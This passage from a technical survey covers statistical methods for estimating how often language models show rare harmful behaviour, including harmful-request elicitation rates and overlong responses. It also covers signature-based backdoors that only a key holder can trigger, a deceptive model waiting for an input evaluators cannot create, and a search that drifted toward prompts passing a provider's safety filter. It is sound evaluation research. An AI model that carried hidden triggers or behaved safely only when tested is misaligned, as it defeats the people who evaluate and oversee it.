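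Later work has made the chain faster. The original version runs the model forward and backward on each candidate before deciding whether to accept it. In *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, Cao, Betancourt and colleagues first screen candidates with a quick gradient-based test and run the model only on those that pass. On the one-layer model, this cut running time by 16.4% with similar accuracy.

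The saving is modest, and on GPT-2, a larger model, both versions of the chain gave estimates far from the true rates, mostly too low. Cao and colleagues suspect that the chains rarely reached the triggering inputs within the 65,536 calls allowed and that the effective sample sizes were tiny. If so, rejecting bad candidates faster doesn't help much unless the chain also finds better ones.

### Reweighting responses to a fixed prompt

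Angell and colleagues fix the prompt and tilt the responses. Their proposal is a version of the target model with its internal activity shifted to make harmful responses more common. The weight of a response is the product of one ratio for each token:

w(y) = Π p(y_t | x, earlier tokens) / g(y_t | x, earlier tokens)

Small differences accumulate in this product. If the logarithms of the ratios vary independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.1, then after 200 tokens, 1,000 samples have an effective sample size of about 135. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the effective sample size is about 0.3, so 1,000 samples are far too few.

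Angell and colleagues limit this effect by mixing the altered model's token probabilities with the original's, or by switching back to the original model after the first part of the response. After the switch, every remaining ratio is 1 and the weight stops changing. Mixing also ensures that the proposal can produce every response the target model can, but the weights can still become large. If the two models are weighted equally, each ratio can be as high as 2, so the product over 200 tokens could in principle reach 2^200.

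To choose the strength of the shift, the mixture and the switching point, they use the cross-entropy method. The aim is to find the settings whose responses are closest to the posterior over harmful responses. The evaluator can't sample from that posterior, so the method starts with a pilot sample from proposals with random settings. It then picks the settings that maximize

average of [pilot weight × (1 if harmful, otherwise 0) × log g(y|x)]

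This selection favors proposals that give high probability to the harmful responses in the pilot sample, especially those the original model is most likely to write. Kinds of harmful response absent from the pilot sample don't affect the choice. Angell and colleagues ran the selection on 10% of their queries and used the chosen proposal for all the queries.

On the 313 StrongREJECT requests, importance sampling estimates from 1,000 samples generally agreed with plain Monte Carlo estimates from 10,000. Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall. It could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples. At that probability, 500 ordinary responses would include no harmful ones about 95% of the time. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts in response to harmless but leading questions, and the gains were larger when the behavior was rarer.

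The comparison with brute-force estimates can't verify much smaller probabilities. Ten harmful responses in 10,000 give an estimate of 1 in 1,000, with a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. Angell and colleagues also left out queries whose brute-force estimate was zero. If a query's true rate is 1 in 100,000, a brute-force estimate from 10,000 samples is nonzero only about 10% of the time. When it is nonzero, it is at least ten times too high, so a correct importance-sampling estimate would look at least ten times too low.

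False alarms from the judge can also raise the estimate by more than their share of the samples. A harmless response is often more probable under the original model than under the proposal, so its weight can exceed 1. If the judge wrongly flags one response with a weight above 1 among 1,000 samples, the estimate rises by more than 1 in 1,000. For a behavior with a true rate of 1 in 10,000, that error is more than ten times the true rate.

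### How repeated sampling changes which model looks safer

The same study tested repeated sampling on three models besides the two mentioned earlier. The table gives the share of the 313 requests that received at least one harmful response.

| Model | One response, most probable tokens | 10,000 random responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
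| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With few random responses per request, the 8B Llama model answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after about 1,000 responses.

Counting the requests that get at least one harmful response can also be misleading. Suppose one model responds harmfully to each request 1 time in 5,000. Another responds harmfully 1 time in 50 to a fifth of the requests and never to the rest. After 10,000 responses per request, the first model has responded harmfully at least once to about 86% of requests and the second to 20%, but the second has produced 20 times as many harmful responses overall. Estimating the elicitation probability of each request, as Angell and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

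Those probabilities depend heavily on wording. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was 5 in a trillion for the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 for the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings. Picking the highest of 25 estimates favors overestimates, but plain sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful responses more often.

Angell and colleagues then used estimates for 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst elicitation probability among the other 70%. If F(τ) is the share of requests whose elicitation probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds τ is

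1 − F(τ)^n

The predictions were accurate, but the test was easier than predicting the behavior of a released model. The researchers split the rewordings into two groups at random. Each of the 309 original requests had 25 rewordings, so nearly every request had some in both groups. Users of a released model would also ask about subjects that these requests didn't cover.

An evaluator could estimate the behavior probability by averaging such estimates over prompts from the reference distribution. This would work well for the bedtime stories and ordinary prompts in the goblin example. But most samples of 10,000 prompts would still contain no dungeon requests, so the evaluator would have to sample from a distribution where those requests are more common.

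### Training the proposal on much rarer events

Angell and colleagues need examples of the behavior to build and tune their proposal, but finding those examples is the main problem when the event has a probability of 1 in 10^9. Yang and colleagues instead train a copy of the target model to raise a substitute score that they can compute before the event has ever occurred. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, penalizes the copy for departing from the original model's token probabilities. It strengthens the penalty when the effective sample size falls below a target and relaxes it when the weights are more even.

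Ideally, the penalty would be D, the chi-squared divergence, since that determines the variance. But D depends most on responses that the copy rarely writes, which a training batch usually misses. Yang and colleagues instead use the reverse KL divergence, which is easier to measure because it depends on the responses the copy does write. It discourages the copy from concentrating too heavily on a few responses, but it can't restore kinds of response that the substitute score doesn't capture.

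The substitute score has to favor all the important ways the behavior can occur, even if it also favors some responses without the behavior. If the behavior is mentioning goblins, a score that favors any fantasy creature would waste samples on elves and dragons, but the final estimate would count those responses as zero. A score that favors dungeon scenes could miss the goblins in bedtime stories and make the estimate far too low.

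The researchers tested the method on 319 events in GPT-2 Small and the larger Gemma-2. In most of the tests, the event was a chosen token appearing anywhere in a response. They could measure the true rates of these events precisely even if the token never appeared in their samples. At each step of an ordinary response, they recorded the probability that the token would come next, and they summed these probabilities until the token first appeared. The expected value of this sum is exactly the event's probability, and each response contributes to the estimate for every token in the vocabulary. For the rarest events in 50-token responses from GPT-2, the standard error was 0.74% of the estimated rate.

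The table shows the number of samples needed on GPT-2 for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true rate. The first row averages over ten events. The last column divides the computation for plain Monte Carlo by that for Iterative Unalignment, including training.

| Event | True rate | Plain samples | Reweighted samples | Saving in computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen token in 50 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 92.4 million | 1,103 | 949 times |
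| "the", "was" and "connect" in that order, in 10 tokens | 1.25 × 10^-6 | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| The same words in any order | 3.72 × 10^-6 | 804,821 | 4,096 | 11 times |
| "the", "was" and "and" in that order, in 10 tokens | 0.00259 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 times |

For the common event in the last row, the method takes about 59 times as much computation as plain Monte Carlo, because training each single-token proposal takes 38,400 samples and other events need a similar amount of training. Events that can occur in any order are harder, since the proposal has to cover every order. Results on Gemma-2 were less accurate, though still far better than plain sampling.

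A factor of ten is a loose standard, but it can still distinguish a rate of 10^-8 from one of 10^-5. With only 128 samples after training, the 95th-percentile error for events rarer than 1 in 10^7 on GPT-2 was a factor of about 15. These tests were favorable because the substitute score was the log probability of the token that defined the event. A behavior such as deceiving a user has no equally direct score, and in the researchers' preliminary experiments, errors grew as the score matched the event less closely.

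In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman and colleagues (2026) sample rare responses with Markov chains instead of training a proposal, and report a 10^8-fold improvement over direct sampling. Yang and colleagues tried this approach on their single-token events, using 1.38 times as much computation as their own method. It was accurate for moderately rare events but found no instances of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000. The two results concern different tasks, since Dorman and colleagues studied numerical scores such as readability, which can change gradually as the chain edits a response. Yang and colleagues also note that nobody had independently measured the true rates of the most extreme scores.

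### Lower bounds from a trained generator

The objective for training a generator, with both coefficients set to 1, also gives a lower bound on the behavior probability. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

log p(B) ≥ E[log p(x) + log p(B|x) − log q(x)]

where the average on the right is over prompts from the generator. The bound holds for any generator, whatever objective trained it, and the shortfall is the KL divergence from the posterior. A generator that writes only bedtime stories, in the right proportions, gives a bound of 1.0 in 100,000, which is 84% of the true rate. One that writes each kind of prompt a third of the time gives only 0.62 in 100,000, although it covers all three kinds. A high bound therefore doesn't imply good coverage.

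The formula requires the elicitation probability of each prompt. Estimating it from 20 responses doesn't work for rare behavior, because a count of zero has a logarithm of minus infinity. Using a second proposal for the responses avoids this. If g writes only responses that show the behavior, the same inequality gives, for a fixed prompt,

log p(B|x) ≥ E[log p(y|x) − log g(y|x)]

The propensity bound (PRBO), which the nonprofit research lab Transluce introduced in 2025, belongs to this family. According to Transluce's summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, the bound covers "how often and how much" responses meet a criterion written in ordinary language. To include "how much", the evaluator can add the logarithm of a judge's score to the average above, which gives a lower bound on the log of the average score. The result no longer separates frequency from severity, because a model that always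 scores 0.1 has the same average as one that scores 1 in a tenth of its responses and 0 in the rest.

Transluce uses the bound to guide its search for prompts. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, the lab explains that reinforcement learning gets very few rewards when the behavior is rare, and that sampling from a separate proposal model provides a smoother signal. Suppose one prompt produces the behavior once in a million responses and another once in 100,000. Direct sampling would probably find no examples for either prompt. If the response proposal's KL divergence from the posterior is 2 for both, the bounds are 0.14 and 1.4 in a million, which rank the prompts correctly. If the proposal fits one prompt much worse than the other, the search may choose the wrong prompt.

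With this signal, Transluce trained agents to write realistic prompts for open models including Llama, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. The agents found behaviors the researchers had not known about, including encouragement of self-harm in response to ordinary-looking prompts. A lower bound is useful evidence for such a discovery because it shows that the behavior occurs at least that often on the prompt, provided the judge is right and the evaluator has averaged over enough samples.

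A low bound may mean that the behavior is rare, or that the proposal is poor at producing the responses the target model would write. The true rate could be 1 in 10 even when the bound is 1 in a trillion, so a low bound does not show that a model is safe.

Importance-sampling estimates have a similar asymmetry. They are never negative and their average is the true rate, p(B), so by Markov's inequality they exceed 20 times that rate at most 5% of the time. Dividing an estimate by 20 therefore gives a lower limit with at least 95% confidence. The estimate gives no comparable upper limit, because a proposal that almost never reaches the main triggering inputs can produce a tiny estimate nearly every time. Plain Monte Carlo does give an upper limit. If 30,000 random runs show no instance of the behavior, its rate is below about 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, provided the judge doesn't miss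 any. Lowering that limit to 1 in a billion would take about 3 billion runs.

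## Estimating a rare behavior through stages of rising severity

Importance sampling works well only if the evaluator already has a proposal that produces the main kinds of triggering input or response. Without one, the evaluator can approach the behavior in steps. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one prompt in a million gets a response longer than 8,000 tokens. If the evaluator chooses lengths L₁ < L₂ < … < L₆ = 8,000 so that a tenth of the prompts survive each step, then

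P(length > L₆) = P(length > L₁) × P(length > L₂ | length > L₁) × … × P(length > L₆ | length > L₅)

Every factor is 0.1, and 1,000 independent samples are enough to estimate a probability of 0.1 with a relative error of about 10%. Samples for the later factors are hard to get by plain sampling, because only one prompt in 100,000 has a response longer than L₅.

Subset simulation, which Au and Beck introduced in 2001 to estimate how often engineered structures fail, grows these samples from earlier ones. It belongs to a family of methods called multilevel splitting. A typical version has five steps:

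1. Draw 1,000 inputs from the reference distribution, run the target model on each, and score the responses.
2. Set a threshold that the top 100 scores reach, and keep those 100 inputs.
3. Run a Markov chain for nine steps from each of the 100. The chain follows the Metropolis–Hastings rule for the reference distribution but also rejects any candidate that scores below the threshold. This gives 1,000 inputs above the threshold.
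4. Return to step 2 with the new population, and stop when the next threshold would reach the target behavior.
5. Multiply the share of the last population that shows the behavior by 0.1 for each threshold passed.

The chains need almost no warm-up because the 100 survivors already follow the reference distribution restricted to high scores. The chains only have to replace copies with new inputs.

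For an event with a probability of one in a million, this takes 5,500 runs. If all the samples were independent, the error would be about 23%, and plain Monte Carlo would need about 18 million runs to reach the same error. In practice, the samples are correlated, which makes the error larger.

Webb and colleagues brought splitting to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018). *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) describes their target as the probability that a random disturbance of an input changes the network's answer. Formal verification had usually checked only whether any such disturbance exists. Splitting suits image classifiers because they score each possible label, and these scores show how close a disturbed image is to being misclassified.

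### RareTrap's walk through prompts

RareTrap, the September 2026 method of Eshra and colleagues, applies subset simulation to the Gaussian vectors that it turns into prompts. Each vector z has 200 numbers. For position ℓ in a 40-token prompt, the method computes the point

e_ℓ(z) = μ + C^(1/2) Q R_ℓ z

in the space where the surrogate model represents its tokens. Here μ is the average of the surrogate's token vectors and C describes their spread. Q places the 200 numbers in the surrogate's larger space, and R_ℓ is a rotation that differs from one position to the next. The program draws Q and the rotations at random once, then keeps them fixed. A small change in z moves all 40 points slightly, but the prompt changes only where a point comes closer to a different token. Nothing in the formula favors grammatical text.

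At each step of a chain, the program proposes a small random change to each of the 200 numbers and accepts or rejects it according to the Gaussian density. It then sends the new prompt to the target model and keeps the new vector only if the response scores high enough. Each step takes one call to the target model and uses only its response, so the method also works on commercial models.

Eshra and colleagues used it, with Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, to estimate how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 produces at least 20,000 tokens at high reasoning effort.

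| Population | New model calls | Next threshold, in tokens | Share that reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: independent prompts | 1,000 | 878 | 0.1 |
| 2: responses of at least 878 tokens | 900 | 1,719 | 0.1 |
| 3: at least 1,719 tokens | 900 | 8,118 | 0.1 |
| 4: at least 8,118 tokens | 900 | 20,000 (target) | 0.335 |

The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or 3.35 in 10,000, from 3,700 calls. The same number of plain samples would contain about 1.2 such responses on average, and none 29% of the time. If the samples were independent, the staged estimate would have an error of about 17%. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 100,000 calls to match that.

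For the open models, the researchers always took the most probable token, so each prompt had only one response. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, they used the provider's default random sampling. The procedure remains valid if each vector keeps the response it was accepted with, and the result then averages over randomness in both the prompt and the response.

GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning effort, reached 20,000 tokens on 1.31% of prompts. In nearly all these cases, hidden reasoning used the whole budget and the user would have seen no text. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only about 30% by the fourth level, as the search moved toward prompts that passed the filter.

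### How far to trust RareTrap's figures

Eshra and colleagues compared their method with plain Monte Carlo on four combinations of model, surrogate and behavior, running their method five times on each. For every combination, the average of the five estimates fell within the 95% interval from plain Monte Carlo, as did most of the individual estimates. The researchers claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these comparisons cover. More levels would let the method estimate the probability of much rarer events, but they haven't validated such estimates.

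The choice of surrogate can matter far more than sampling error. With its own token vectors as the surrogate, Nemotron Nano 9B produced at least 20,000 tokens on 54.5% of prompts, but with Qwen3-0.6B the figure was 0.93%. For Mistral 7B, the same change raised the rate from 1.9% to 9.0%. Across the tests, changing the surrogate raised or lowered the estimate by up to two orders of magnitude. The length of z also affects the estimate. With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, the rate for Qwen3-14B rose from 0.077% when z had 100 numbers to 0.55% when it had 400.

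These rates describe different sets of prompts, so comparing models makes sense only if the surrogate and settings stay the same. With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate for all ten open models, rates of overlong responses ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning.

The intermediate populations also help show what goes wrong. For OLMo-3-7B, the median response grew from 69 tokens in the first population to 651 in the second and 4,159 in the third. Developers could use prompts from the last population as test cases, then estimate the rate again after a fix.

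### Splitting partly written responses

For a fixed prompt, the stages can track the response as the model writes it. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues adapted Weighted Ensemble sampling from molecular simulation for this purpose. The method generates many responses in parallel and regularly shifts computation toward the most promising ones.

Suppose the prompt asks for a bedtime story and the behavior is mentioning a goblin. The evaluator starts 100 stories, each with a weight of 0.01. After a few sentences, the method sorts them into a bin of 98 stories about farms and families and a bin of 2 in which someone enters a cave. It then draws 50 stories from each bin, with replacement. Each story drawn from the cave bin gets a weight of 0.02/50, or 0.0004, and each story drawn from the other bin gets a weight of 0.98/50, or 0.0196. The target model continues all 100 stories as it normally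 would, and the method repeats the sorting at later checkpoints. If 3 of the 50 cave stories end up with a goblin and no others do, the estimate is 3 × 0.0004, or 0.0012.

The expected value of the estimate is the true elicitation probability, however the evaluator chooses the bins. Consider a story of weight w in a bin with total weight W and n places. Each draw picks this story with probability w/W, and each copy has weight W/n, so the expected total weight of its copies is

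n × (w/W) × (W/n) = w

Resampling therefore leaves each story's expected weight unchanged. The original model writes every continuation, so the estimate needs no other correction. Poor bins make the estimates vary more from run to run, but they don't shift the average.

Ideally, each bin would hold stories with similar chances of mentioning a goblin by the end. A judge's score for the unfinished text predicts this poorly at first, because a story that will mention a goblin on its second page may look ordinary on its first. Liu and colleagues therefore group responses by the model's internal activity at first and by the judge's score later.

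### Learning which beginnings are promising

In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) train a function, the twist ψ, that assigns a positive number to any partial response. The ideal twist is proportional to the probability that the finished response will show the behavior.

Sequential Monte Carlo extends many partial responses one token at a time and copies or drops them according to their weights. If the original model writes the next token, the weight of that step is

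ψ(response with the new token) / ψ(response before it)

If a story's twist rises from 0.001 to 0.02 when the story enters a cave, that step has a weight of 20, and the story gets about 20 times as many copies as one whose twist stays the same. The sampler can also use the twist to choose tokens, by multiplying each next token's probability by the twist of the resulting text. The weight then includes the usual correction for sampling from a proposal.

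At the last token, the method replaces the twist in the numerator with 1 if the behavior occurred and 0 if it didn't. The estimate is the average weight at each step, multiplied together across all steps. A wrong twist doesn't bias the estimate for a single response without copying, because each twist appears once in a numerator and once in the next denominator. The twists therefore cancel, leaving 1 or 0 as in plain Monte Carlo. Zhao and colleagues show that the expected value is also correct with copying.

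A classifier trained to recognize beginnings that lead to the behavior could also estimate the rate directly. *Foresight* (2026) points out that such an estimate is biased if the classifier is poorly calibrated, and that it has no error bar. Using the classifier as a twist avoids both problems.

Training a twist requires examples of the behavior, though, and Yang and colleagues note that collecting them can itself be a rare-event problem. *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, August 2026) combines twists with intermediate levels. In principle, this could ease the shortage, since responses that pass an easy threshold can serve as training examples for a harder one.

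### Results for fixed prompts

In their main test, Liu and colleagues estimated how often a small story-writing model, TinyStories-33M, continues a children's story in a toxic way. Plain sampling with 1,048,576 responses gave a rate of 1.24 in 100,000. Each method then had 14,336 samples per estimate, and the researchers repeated the test with 40 random seeds. A method's gain is the number of plain samples needed for the same accuracy, divided by the number it used.

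| Method | Average estimate, per 100,000 | Estimates of zero | Gain over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo, calculated | 1.24 | 84% | 1 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 12.5% | About 0.5 |
| Angell and colleagues' method | 1.67 | 10.9% | About 0.6 |
| Weighted Ensemble, random bins | 2.14 | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| Weighted Ensemble, judge's score only | 1.86 | 5.9% | 0.38 |
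| Weighted Ensemble, internal activity, then score | 1.29 | 2.9% | 2.16 |

The paper gives no gains for the second and third rows, but the values shown follow from the spread of the estimates. Both methods did worse than plain sampling by this measure. They returned far fewer zeros because they usually found some toxic responses, but occasional very high estimates increased the variance.

The last row shows the best of three versions that used internal activity. Their gains ranged from 1.0 to 2.2. Even for the best version, a single estimate had a standard deviation of 2.0 in 100,000, which is larger than the rate itself. The estimates averaged within 4% of the reference, but the reference is based on only about 13 toxic responses, so it has an error of about 28%.

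On requests for harmful content, Weighted Ensemble helped more when the behavior was rarer. For a request about illegal goods, it estimated a rate of 3.1 in 1,000 using 1,024 samples from Llama-3.1-8B, while 10,000 plain samples gave 2.5 in 1,000. Its standard deviation over five runs was 0.68 in 1,000, less than half the 1.56 in 1,000 that plain sampling would have with 1,024 samples. For a disinformation request with a rate of 26 in 1,000, the two methods had about the same standard deviation.

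Weighted Ensemble samples also remain useful if the evaluator changes the definition of the behavior. In another story test, the researchers lowered the toxicity threshold from 5 to 3 after sampling, which raised the reference rate from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. Reusing the old samples gave an estimate of 28.5 for one Weighted Ensemble version but 11.3 for twisted sequential Monte Carlo. A proposal tuned to very toxic stories seldom produces the milder ones that the new definition includes.

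### Bounds from both sides

The previous section's lower bound on a behavior's probability becomes looser as the proposal gets worse, and there was no matching upper bound. Zhao and colleagues provide one for cases where the evaluator has an exact sample from the posterior. For ordinary importance sampling with a proposal q, where w is the weight of a sample that shows the behavior and 0 otherwise,

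average of log w over samples from q = log p(B) − KL(q ‖ posterior)

average of log w over samples from the posterior = log p(B) + KL(posterior ‖ q)

The first line is the lower bound and the second is the upper bound. The gap between them is the sum of the two KL divergences, so a small gap means the estimate is accurate and the proposal is close to the posterior. Zhao and colleagues derive similar bounds for sequential Monte Carlo, where the upper bound requires one exact sample among the parallel responses. They use the gap to check whether trained generators have dropped some kinds of response.

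The same formulas apply to prompt generators. The generator in the previous section that writes each kind of goblin prompt a third of the time gives a lower bound of 0.62 in 100,000 and an upper bound of 2.06, and the true value is 1.19. A generator that writes only bedtime stories gives a lower bound of 1.0, but its upper bound is infinite because it never writes the other two kinds.

However, the upper bound is an average over the posterior, so one exact sample may not reveal the problem. The sample has an 84% chance of being a bedtime story. If it is one, the calculation for the generator that writes only bedtime stories gives an apparent upper bound of 1.0 in 100,000, which is below the true rate. Exact samples also take a lot of compute to obtain when the behavior is rare.

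### Tilted chains and learned scores

Dorman and colleagues gradually increase a bias toward extreme scores instead of using strict thresholds. Each step of their Markov chain cuts the current response at some point and has the model rewrite the rest. They run the chain at ten bias strengths in each direction. They then use a method from computational chemistry that treats all the samples as draws from one mixture and solves for the unknown normalizing constants together, which gives probabilities under the original model.

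They used this to measure how often TinyStories-8M, a model trained on children's stories, writes text that is hard to read. For some of the rarest scores, using the full chains instead of the first half changed the estimate by nearly its own size, so those estimates are probably accurate only to an order of magnitude. Some of the highest-scoring texts were nonsense about a friend named "Trurururu", with the syllable repeated dozens of times. The search exploited a weakness in the readability formula, which counts long words as difficult even when they are meaningless.

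*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the handmade score in subset simulation with a learned one. A network represents each input as a vector, and the score measures how close that vector is to the vectors of known failures. On handwritten digits, where plain sampling gave the true failure rate, the average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than with a handmade score, which led to consistent overestimates.

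They also tested mixtures of ordinary and attack conversations, using the internal activity of the safety classifier Llama Guard 3. Their estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average, but the reference rates had a margin of error of about 28%, which is too large to confirm that accuracy. This version also requires labeled failures from the same mixture to build the score and to correct the final estimate for the classifier's mistakes.

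*SCARCE* also gives a bound that holds even if the evaluator stops early. If the estimate for each level is not too high on average, there is at most a 5% chance that the running estimate ever exceeds 20 times the true value. As with importance sampling, the bound protects against large overestimates but not against missing most of the behavior.

### Behavior that gives no warning

Staged methods need a score that rises before the behavior occurs. Response length works well because prompts with somewhat long responses are often close to prompts whose responses never end. When Eshra and colleagues raised the limit for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B from 20,000 tokens to 100,000, the rate at which responses reached the limit fell only from 16% to 11.5%. Responses that failed to stop usually ran to the limit, so the useful thresholds were far below it.

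Many serious behaviors have no such scale. A model with a planted backdoor may respond normally to every prompt that lacks the exact trigger. All those prompts then get the same score, so the scores can't guide the search. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent whose combination of tool calls deletes important data. The ideal score for a partial response would be the probability that it leads to the deletion, but before the first token that probability is the rate the evaluator wants to estimate. Calculating it exactly for ten tokens of GPT-2 would require adding up the probabilities of about 10^47 continuations.

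As with importance sampling, a substitute score that favors dungeon scenes can miss the goblins in bedtime stories. More samples don't remove this bias, because the product formula is correct only if every case of the behavior passes all the thresholds. Weighted Ensemble sampling avoids the bias because it keeps some responses in every occupied bin, but poorly chosen bins can still leave too few bedtime stories to find the goblins reliably.

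### Ties in the score

The standard formula multiplies by 0.1 at each level, which is wrong when many responses have the same score. Suppose 5% of responses score above 275 and another 25% score exactly 275. The threshold for the top tenth is 275, but 30% of the responses reach it, so multiplying by 0.1 makes the estimate three times too low.

If the next threshold is also 275, every response in the population already reaches it. The correct factor is then 1, and using 0.1 makes the estimate another ten times too low. Eshra and colleagues saw thresholds get stuck like this when they tested Qwen3-14B with vectors of only 100 numbers. In the length test, the first two thresholds were both 275. In the repetition test, thresholds got stuck twice. Both runs took 5,500 calls, and the researchers reported no probability for either. They acknowledge that their program doesn't correct for ties. Multiplying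 by the share of samples that actually reach each threshold would fix the formula, but a stuck level would still use 900 calls without making progress.

### Populations with one ancestor

The inputs in the last population all descend from the first 1,000, and often from only a few of them. After the first level, there are 100 families of ten inputs each. If the next 100 survivors were chosen at random, about 35 families would disappear. In practice, more disappear, because inputs in the same family tend to have similar scores and so survive or get eliminated together. After several levels, 1,000 different prompts may all be variations on one of the original prompts.

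The first population may also lack the most important kind of input. In the goblin example, a sample of 1,000 random prompts includes no bedtime stories 37% of the time. If the chains can't get from other prompts to a bedtime story, the run misses 84% of the behavior, and nothing in the later levels would reveal this.

Copying partial responses carries the same risk. *Cache Coherent Resampling for Efficient Test Time Scaling in LLM Reasoning* applies sequential Monte Carlo to mathematics problems and finds that a very low effective sample size at any point strongly predicts failure. In Liu and colleagues' story test, random bins returned zero more often than plain sampling would have, because copying responses at random gives no guidance and leaves fewer independent responses.

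An evaluator can record which initial sample each later sample descends from and count how many distinct ancestors remain at the end. Repeating the whole procedure from new random inputs gives a more reliable error estimate than the formula for independent samples. But repeated runs can agree because they all missed the same kind of input, so some should start with a larger first population or include known triggering inputs as a check. The evaluator should use runs with added inputs only to look for missed kinds of input, because the added inputs don't follow the reference distribution and would bias the estimated rate.

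## Estimating a rare behavior when no example has been found

Reweighting and staged sampling usually return zero if no sample shows the behavior. Other methods use indirect evidence, such as the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, or the probability of the behavior on prompts that almost never trigger it. These methods can give a positive estimate without an example, but they must make assumptions about unobserved cases.

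Wu and Hilton use a hash function to show that estimating a behavior's probability can be easier than finding an input that triggers it. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns any text into 256 bits that look random, and nobody knows a practical way to find a text that gives a chosen output. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its prompt, and the target behavior is outputting one particular hash. No optimizer, Markov chain or trained generator will find a triggering input. But the 2^256 possible outputs should all be about equally likely, so the behavior's probability is about 2^-256, or 10^-77.

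The accuracy of this figure depends on the number of possible inputs. If the reference distribution covers 2^300 equally likely prompts, about 2^44 of them give the chosen hash, and the estimate is accurate to better than one part in a million. If it covers only 2^100 prompts, almost certainly none gives that hash, so the true probability is zero. The estimate is then the average probability over all the hashes the evaluator might have chosen.

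The argument also assumes that nobody computed the target hash from a known input. If the target is the hash of "hello", and one user in a thousand sends "hello", the true probability is 0.001. The evaluator couldn't tell this from the hash alone and would have to know where the target came from.

### Backdoors that only one person can trigger

A planted backdoor can exploit this weakness. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed how to build one from a digital signature, a string that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model checks each input for a valid signature and changes its answer if it finds one. Without the key, finding an input on which the altered and original models differ would mean forging a signature, so searches fail and the model's ordinary behavior doesn't reveal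 the backdoor. For some simple types of model, they also hid the backdoor from people who can read the weights, under a further cryptographic assumption.

The backdoor is consistent with the hash argument. If a random string passes the signature check with probability 2^-128, the behavior is that rare on random prompts. But if one in a million real prompts is a signed prompt from the key holder, the behavior's probability in real traffic is at least one in a million. Nobody else can write those prompts, so an evaluator can't include them in the reference distribution.

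| | Hash of the prompt | Signature backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Why searches fail | Nobody can invert the hash function | Nobody can forge a signature |
| Why the behavior is rare on random prompts | All outputs are about equally likely | Very few strings are valid signatures |
| What a low estimate for real traffic assumes | Nobody chose the target from a known prompt | The key holder never uses the model |
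| What could correct the estimate | Knowing how someone chose the target | Knowing how someone produced the weights |

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* raises a similar problem that involves no outside attacker. A model that pretends to be safe might wait for an input that it expects to receive one day but evaluators can't create, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle. The center hopes to detect such cases using information about how training produced the model, but has no working method for this.

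Even inaccurate estimates might still catch less careful models. The center argues that harmful plans are too complex for a benign model to produce by accident, whereas a model that pretends to be safe would occasionally misjudge whether it was in a test. If those mistakes happened once in a trillion inputs, red teams would never find one, but an estimate anywhere near that rate would be far higher than the rate expected of a benign model.

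### Extrapolating from internal activity

Wu and Hilton propose an alternative to searching, which they call activation extrapolation. The target behavior is again that the model ranks a chosen token first. On an ordinary input, that token's logit is some amount below the highest logit.

Their Gaussian baseline fits a bell curve to this shortfall over many inputs and calculates the probability that the shortfall reaches zero. Suppose the shortfall averages 16 with a standard deviation of 2. Zero is then 8 standard deviations from the average, and the bell curve gives a probability of about 6 × 10^-16. A Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails, gives about 2 in a million with the same average and standard deviation and 10 degrees of freedom. That is more than three billion times higher, but even if the Student-t distribution were correct, a test with 65,536 inputs would find no instance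 of the behavior 87% of the time. The data can show which curve fits better within the range of the sample, but the estimate depends on the curve's shape beyond that range.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses more of the model's internal activity. It works with the final activation, the list of numbers from which the model computes all its logits:

1. Run the model on n ordinary inputs and record the final activation for each.
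2. Whiten the activations. This means shifting, rotating and rescaling them so that every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1, and no two coordinates are correlated.
3. Choose a direction that favors the target token, and split each whitened activation u into a part a along that direction and a remainder b. Whitening makes the two parts uncorrelated.
4. Combine the a from each input with the b from every input, which gives n² synthetic activations.
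5. Calculate the share of these for which the target token would have the highest logit.

Suppose that out of 65,536 inputs, 20 have a large enough a and 50 have a suitable b, but no input has both. Plain Monte Carlo gives an estimate of zero. QLD counts 20 × 50 = 1,000 successful combinations of a and b out of about 4.3 billion, which gives an estimated probability of 2.3 in 10 million. For each b, the values of a that put the target token first form a single interval, so the computer can sort the values of a and count those inside the interval instead of checking every combination.

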